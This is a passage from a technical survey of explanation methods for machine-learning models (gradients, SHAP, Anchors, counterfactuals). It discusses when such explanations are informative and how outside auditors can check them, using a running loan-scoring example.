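A counterexample to a rule is also a counterfactual. The toad, for example, is a changed version of the pit viper that still satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. Proving that a rule has no exceptions means proving that no such counterfactual exists, so the same solver can test both kinds of explanation. Showing that no change smaller than a given counterfactual would alter the prediction also requires an exhaustive search, which Mayne and colleagues could do for language models only because their tasks were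 small.

### Objections to known answers

A planted reason may favour explanations that share its form. The white-box study used logistic regression, which has a weight for each feature, so it could score only methods that return a number for each feature. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues leave tree models and rules such as those from Anchors to future work. The choice of right answer can also decide whether a feature-scoring method passes. For the lender with log odds of income − 2 × debt, the gradient is always (1, −2), which describes the model perfectly. But an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 has "true" scores of (4, −2), so the gradient fails because it ranks debt above income.

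Pando measures this advantage directly. One of its baselines generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten known answers and has them vote on the other cases. This baseline doesn't use the model's internals, yet it scored within a point of the gradient map in all three conditions. Knowing that the rule was a tree therefore helped about as much as seeing the gradients. The gradient map still helped despite looking nothing like a tree, so this comparison doesn't discredit it. But the results may not carry over to models that combine small effects from many features.

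Another objection is that a trained model may not use the planted reason. If a tester trains a network on the decisions of the lender who considers only debt, the network may learn to use second credit cards instead, and an explanation that correctly reports this will fail the test. Zhong and colleagues reduced the risk by keeping only models that matched the planted rule on more than 95 per cent of cases. This filter works because they generated the cases at random, so no field could be a proxy for another. Suppose a field decides the answer at only one of the eight final tests in a four-field tree, and so affects about one case in eight. A model that didn't use that field would get about half of these cases wrong, or 6 per cent of all cases, and would fail the filter. On real records with correlated features, 95 per cent agreement would be much weaker evidence.

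The planted answer can also include a field that doesn't matter. Zhong and colleagues drew the answers at the ends of each tree at random, keeping yes and no roughly balanced. A tree with two fields has four ends, and in two of the six ways to label half of them "yes", the second field makes no difference. Unless the researchers removed such trees, the planted answer for some models lists a field the model doesn't need. Zhong and colleagues also don't assume that the network contains anything like a tree. The test can establish which fields the answer depends on, but not how the network computes the answer. Knowing the fields is enough to judge a rule or a saliency map.

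Exact checks avoid these objections because they examine the trained model as it is, without planting anything. Their limits are practical. Someone has to translate the model into logic, and the networks that Narodytska and colleagues checked had only about 25 neurons per layer. On German Credit, Anchors took 0.4 seconds per explanation on average, while finding the shortest correct rule took about a minute. The correct rules are also harder to use. An applicant who receives nine conditions instead of two gets a rule without exceptions, but she has more to read and the rule covers fewer people.

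## What a reader can conclude and check from an explanation

An applicant who is given a rule without exceptions knows that everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. An explanation can be correct and still tell her less. For example, "The lender refused you because your score was below zero" is true of every refusal, so it tells her nothing new. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks when an explanation lets its reader draw any conclusion about the model's other predictions, and applies the same criterion to gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals.

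### Informative explanations

The reader starts with some background knowledge about the model f. Günther and colleagues express it as a class F of functions that f might be, such as all linear functions or all decision trees. The output for one input x₀ narrows this class, and an explanation may narrow it further:

Suppose a reader knows that the model f belongs to a set of functions F. From the output f(x₀), the reader can conclude that f is in P, the set of all functions g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀). If the explanation is correct, the reader can also conclude that f is in E, the set of all functions in P for which the same explanation is correct at x₀.

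An explanation can make E smaller than P and still tell the reader almost nothing about the model. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so learning that it is zero at x₀ rules out only the trees that have a split exactly at x₀. Moving such a split slightly gives a tree with almost the same predictions.

The criterion therefore compares the combinations of outputs that functions in P and functions in E can give on a random sample of n inputs. An explanation is informative if, with positive probability, some function in P gives a combination of outputs on the sample that no function in E gives. If that probability is zero for every n, the explanation is fully uninformative. Every combination of outputs that was possible before the explanation is then still possible after it, whatever data the reader cares about.

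How much a reader can conclude from an explanation depends on what she already knows about the model. If she knows only that it is linear, she can work out the whole function from the score and gradient at one input. If she already knew that every slope was 1, she would learn nothing from the gradient.

Linear models also show how fragile this information is. Suppose the reader knows only that the score is within 0.001 of some linear function. A lender could then add the term

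0.001 × sin(10,000 × (debt − 1.5))

to a linear score whose slope for debt is −3. No applicant's score would move by more than 0.001, but the slope at a debt of 1.5 would become 7. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are fully uninformative for such slightly wavy functions, however small the waves.

Averaging solves this problem. With noise of σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad's value for debt depends on the model's outputs all around the applicant, so waves of this height can change it by at most about 0.004. The negative result covers the gradient at a single point, so it doesn't apply to SmoothGrad here.

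### The theorems for each kind of explanation

The table summarises the main results for more complicated models.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model might be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | the reader knows a limit on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the reader knows a limit on the depth |
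| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the reader knows a limit on the depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | always, even for trees of any depth |
| Any valid counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the reader knows a limit on the depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | always, even for trees of any depth and continuous functions |

The negative results all rest on the same idea, which is easiest to see for gradients:

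1. Take any function that fits the prediction, and any finite sample of other inputs.
2. Draw a ball around x₀ that is small enough to contain none of the sample.
3. Inside the ball, change the function so that it has the reported gradient at x₀, and join it smoothly to the rest.

The new function has the reported gradient and the same outputs as the old function on the whole sample, so the gradient doesn't rule out any outputs on that sample. If the slope can change only at a limited rate, the third step fails, because a different gradient at x₀ would also change the outputs some distance away.

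SHAP values depend on much more of the model: its average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. With continuous features, a random sample practically never contains such an input. A deep tree can therefore give any output in a tiny box around each sampled input, then adjust one other box to restore the average, without changing the SHAP values.

SHAP fails in this sense even for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, where it gives each feature's contribution exactly. With the whole population as the baseline, the loan applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 1.5 gets SHAP values of 0 for income and −0.92 for debt. Any other function of debt with the same value at 1.5 and the same population average would also give −0.92, so a reader can't tell from that value how the model treats a debt of 1.4.

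If an Anchors rule for refusal has a precision of 0.95, the model refuses 95 per cent of the people the rule covers, but a reader can't conclude that it refuses any particular applicant. For any thousand applicants who satisfy the rule, a deep enough decision tree could approve all of them by putting each in a tiny region of its own, and still refuse exactly 95 per cent of the people covered. If a solver has confirmed that a rule has no exceptions, the reader can conclude that the model refuses everyone the rule covers. Most of the Anchors rules that Ignatiev and colleagues checked had exceptions.

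A valid counterfactual gives the reader one more known output, but a flexible model can fit that point without changing anywhere else. If the counterfactual is also the nearest one, the reader knows that every input closer to x₀ gets the same prediction as x₀. Most search programs can't guarantee this. Finding the smallest change to any single feature isn't enough either, because that search covers only a few lines through x₀, and a random sample practically never falls on them.

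More explanations don't help either. Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to any finite number of explanations of different inputs, except for overlapping anchors, which might together amount to a rule that always holds.

### How much the loan applicant learns

The criterion gives only a yes-or-no answer. For the loan model, whose score is income − debt², we can calculate the share of all applicants whose decision the reader can work out with certainty.

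The rule "debt at least 1.42 and income at most 2, so refused" guarantees a refusal for about 15 per cent of applicants. The applicant's nearest counterfactual is 0.081 away in straight-line distance, so everyone closer to her than that is also refused, but they make up less than 0.3 per cent of the population.

What a reader can conclude from the gradient (1, −3) depends on how fast they think the gradient can change. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, the score of someone at distance r from the applicant differs from the linear estimate by at most βr²/2. The true value of β for this lender is 2, but the reader may know only a larger upper bound.

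| Known limit β | Certainly refused | Certainly approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 44% |
| 20 | 2% | 0% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0% |
| none | 0% | 0% |

With the tightest limit, a reader can determine 59 per cent of all decisions from the score and the gradient together, about four times as many as from the rule. With a limit of 200, the reader can determine almost none this way. The rule has the advantage of needing no such background knowledge, but the reader needs a proof that it has no exceptions.

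An ordinary counterfactual is also useful if the reader knows its score and how fast the score can change. The loan score changes by at most 4.12 per unit of distance. At a debt of 1 and an income of 2, the score is 1, so everyone within 0.24 of that point, about 2 per cent of applicants, gets the loan. At a debt of 1.41 and the same income, the score is 0.012 and the guaranteed region is negligible. A reader can therefore conclude more about other approved applicants from a counterfactual that clears the boundary by a margin, as DiCE's tend to, than from one at the boundary.

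### Whether the worst case matters in practice

The definition's main weakness is its strictness. A rule with 99 per cent precision doesn't exclude the possibility that ten random applicants who satisfy it are all exceptions, even though the probability of this is 10⁻²⁰. Under the definition, a rule with 99.9999 per cent precision is uninformative and one with 100 per cent precision is informative, though no applicant would have reason to treat them differently. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future research.

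This matters more for rules than for the other explanations. If the stated precision is correct, a reader can use it as the probability that the rule's prediction holds for the next person who satisfies the rule, without knowing anything else about the model. A gradient or an ordinary counterfactual has no comparable number. Of the explanations that the theorems call uninformative, rules with exceptions probably lose the least in practice. But the stated precision may be wrong for the population in question, as the counts by Narodytska and colleagues show.

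Some of the positive results are just as far from practice. A tree of depth 20 can have 1,048,576 leaves. A counterfactual is informative about such a tree because it takes up one leaf, and the proof depends on a sample that requires all the others. A reader would learn very little from that counterfactual.

Training also doesn't produce arbitrary functions. In the Pando experiments, gradient maps helped another model predict a network's answers to new cases, even though nobody had proved a limit on how fast that network's slope could change. But real networks are not always smooth enough to make the worst case irrelevant, as the speckled gradient maps of image classifiers show. Günther and colleagues point out that networks trained to resist small input changes often have gradients that people can interpret, which fits their theorem.

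They also suggest a remedy that doesn't restrict the whole model. The provider could report the gradient along with a radius r and a limit δ on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. The reader would then learn how stable the gradient is within r, even if it can change arbitrarily fast elsewhere. The local Lipschitz estimates that researchers usually publish wouldn't be enough, because they give the largest change that a search found, not a guaranteed maximum.

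### Attributions no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study a narrower question. A reader sees a feature's attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she switches to the second when that is true, each for the least favourable model. However she uses the attribution,

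specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin does equally well.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. "Linear" means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to match either hypothesis near the input while varying freely elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet the second assumption.

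An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). The functions x and 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both get an attribution of 1. But at the input, the first has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of −1.

Bilodeau and colleagues also argue that the plain gradient always answers such questions correctly if the change is small enough. This is compatible with the finding that gradients are uninformative, because how small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient. For example, a flat function and the function 1,000t² both have a slope of zero at t = 0, but the second reaches 10 by t = 0.1.

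The problem also occurs outside worst-case models. One example is the set of functions ax² − x, evaluated at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average zero and their squares average 0.75, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 31 per cent of these functions. If the baseline is instead the single value 0.87, which is close to the input, they have opposite signs for only about 1 per cent.

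Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images, to see whether trained models behave this way. They used explanations of these networks to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images.

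The test for the first question was harder for SHAP than necessary because it treated a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would help. For a linear model, a SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Someone with less debt than average therefore gets a positive value for debt, although more debt would hurt her. SHAP would do no better than chance on this test even for many linear models, although a reader who knew the averages could recover every weight from the SHAP values. Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, probably because no value lies below the minimum, so the sign has a consistent meaning. The experiment is good evidence against this common way of reading SHAP values, but weaker evidence that they contain no useful information.

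Attributions can also fail on much simpler models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for single features cannot represent certain very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for whole groups of features can.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, a tester who knows a limit on how fast the model's output can change wants to find out whether changing ten features by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If it can, the tester will detect this more than 90 per cent of the time with about 20,000 queries, and there are no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is practical only for narrow questions.

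### Checking explanations from outside

Whoever controls a model can make any of these explanations misleading, so outsiders may want to check them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who receives only a random set of inputs with the model's predictions and explanations. A group of job applicants who pooled their rejection letters would be in this position.

The auditor wants to know what share of the explanations have a local loss above some tolerance γ. To estimate the loss of one explanation, she needs other people in its region. To find 100 people covered by the loan applicant's rule, she would need about 700 applicants. To find 100 in a region as small as the one the nearest counterfactual guarantees, she would need about 39,000.

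Let λ be the smallest local mass of any explanation, and let ε be the larger of the two errors that the auditor will tolerate, one in the threshold γ and one in the estimated share. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing method there is a model and a set of box-shaped rules for which the method fails at least a third of the time if it has no more than

c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

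inputs, where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. They also describe a method that succeeds with an amount of data roughly proportional to 1/λ, so the size of the regions largely decides whether an audit is possible.

Combining weak evidence from many regions does not get around this. The proof uses two families of models with different shares of bad explanations. An auditor with only a few inputs from each region sees the same patterns with the same probabilities from both families, however many regions she combines.

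The lower bound applies only to very small regions. If the auditor wants the estimated share to be within 0.01, the proof assumes λ is below 1 in 10,000. Anchors rules for tables are usually much broader. In the census experiment by State and colleagues, they covered 17 to 23 per cent of people on average, so an auditor with a few thousand records could check many of the rules. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few features.

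Gradients are harder to audit because a linear function may fit the model only in a tiny neighbourhood. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with data on three concentric spheres, where the model predicts one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation on a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is a third of the data with two features, about 1 in 20,000 with ten, and about 1 in 1.2 billion with 20.

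This example is artificial, but photographs have many thousands of pixels, so the region where a linear function fits the model around one photograph will rarely contain another. Anchors has the same problem with images. Its rules keep some pixels and fill in the rest from other pictures, so the regions they cover consist mainly of composites that would not occur as real photographs.

Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, reach a similar conclusion about anchors by studying a more general problem, estimating a model's average prediction in the region around each input. The amount of data needed depends on how many inputs one can choose so that none lies in another's region, and this number is large when there are many small, separate regions. The paper also shows that the task can be impossible even for someone who knows the model completely, because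 a rule's precision depends on how common different inputs are, which one can learn only from data.

An auditor who can choose her own inputs can generate as many as she likes inside a small region, so small regions are less of an obstacle. But she then measures the loss on artificial inputs, which may not resemble the people the model judges. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the auditor needs more access to the model, but they don't specify what kind.

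Being able to query the model matters even more for counterfactuals. An auditor can check that a counterfactual is valid with one query, whereas a random set of records will almost never contain that exact counterfactual. Checking that it is the nearest one is much harder. A single closer record with the other prediction shows that it isn't, but finding none proves little, because a random sample contains few records close enough to test the claim. Among 1,000 random applicants, only two or three would be closer to the loan applicant than her nearest counterfactual.

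*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) compares counterfactuals and anchors when the auditor can choose her queries. She wants to know whether a linear classifier uses a particular feature, such as a postcode that might stand in for race. The line from an input to its nearest counterfactual is parallel to the classifier's weight vector. One counterfactual is therefore enough to tell her, because if the feature doesn't change, its weight is zero.

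Anchors are less helpful in theory. In the worst case, an anchor covers only inputs that the auditor could already have classified from the prediction alone, so she needs about as many queries as she would without explanations. But in experiments on standard data sets, typical anchors reduced the number of queries considerably.

The result for counterfactuals holds only if the company answers truthfully, the counterfactual is the nearest in straight-line distance, and the auditor knows that the classifier is linear. Companies may not meet these conditions. Suppose a lender's score is income − 2 × debt, and the lender gives counterfactuals that change as few features as possible. It might tell an applicant only to reduce her debt, and an auditor who applied the one-query test would wrongly conclude that the lender ignores income.
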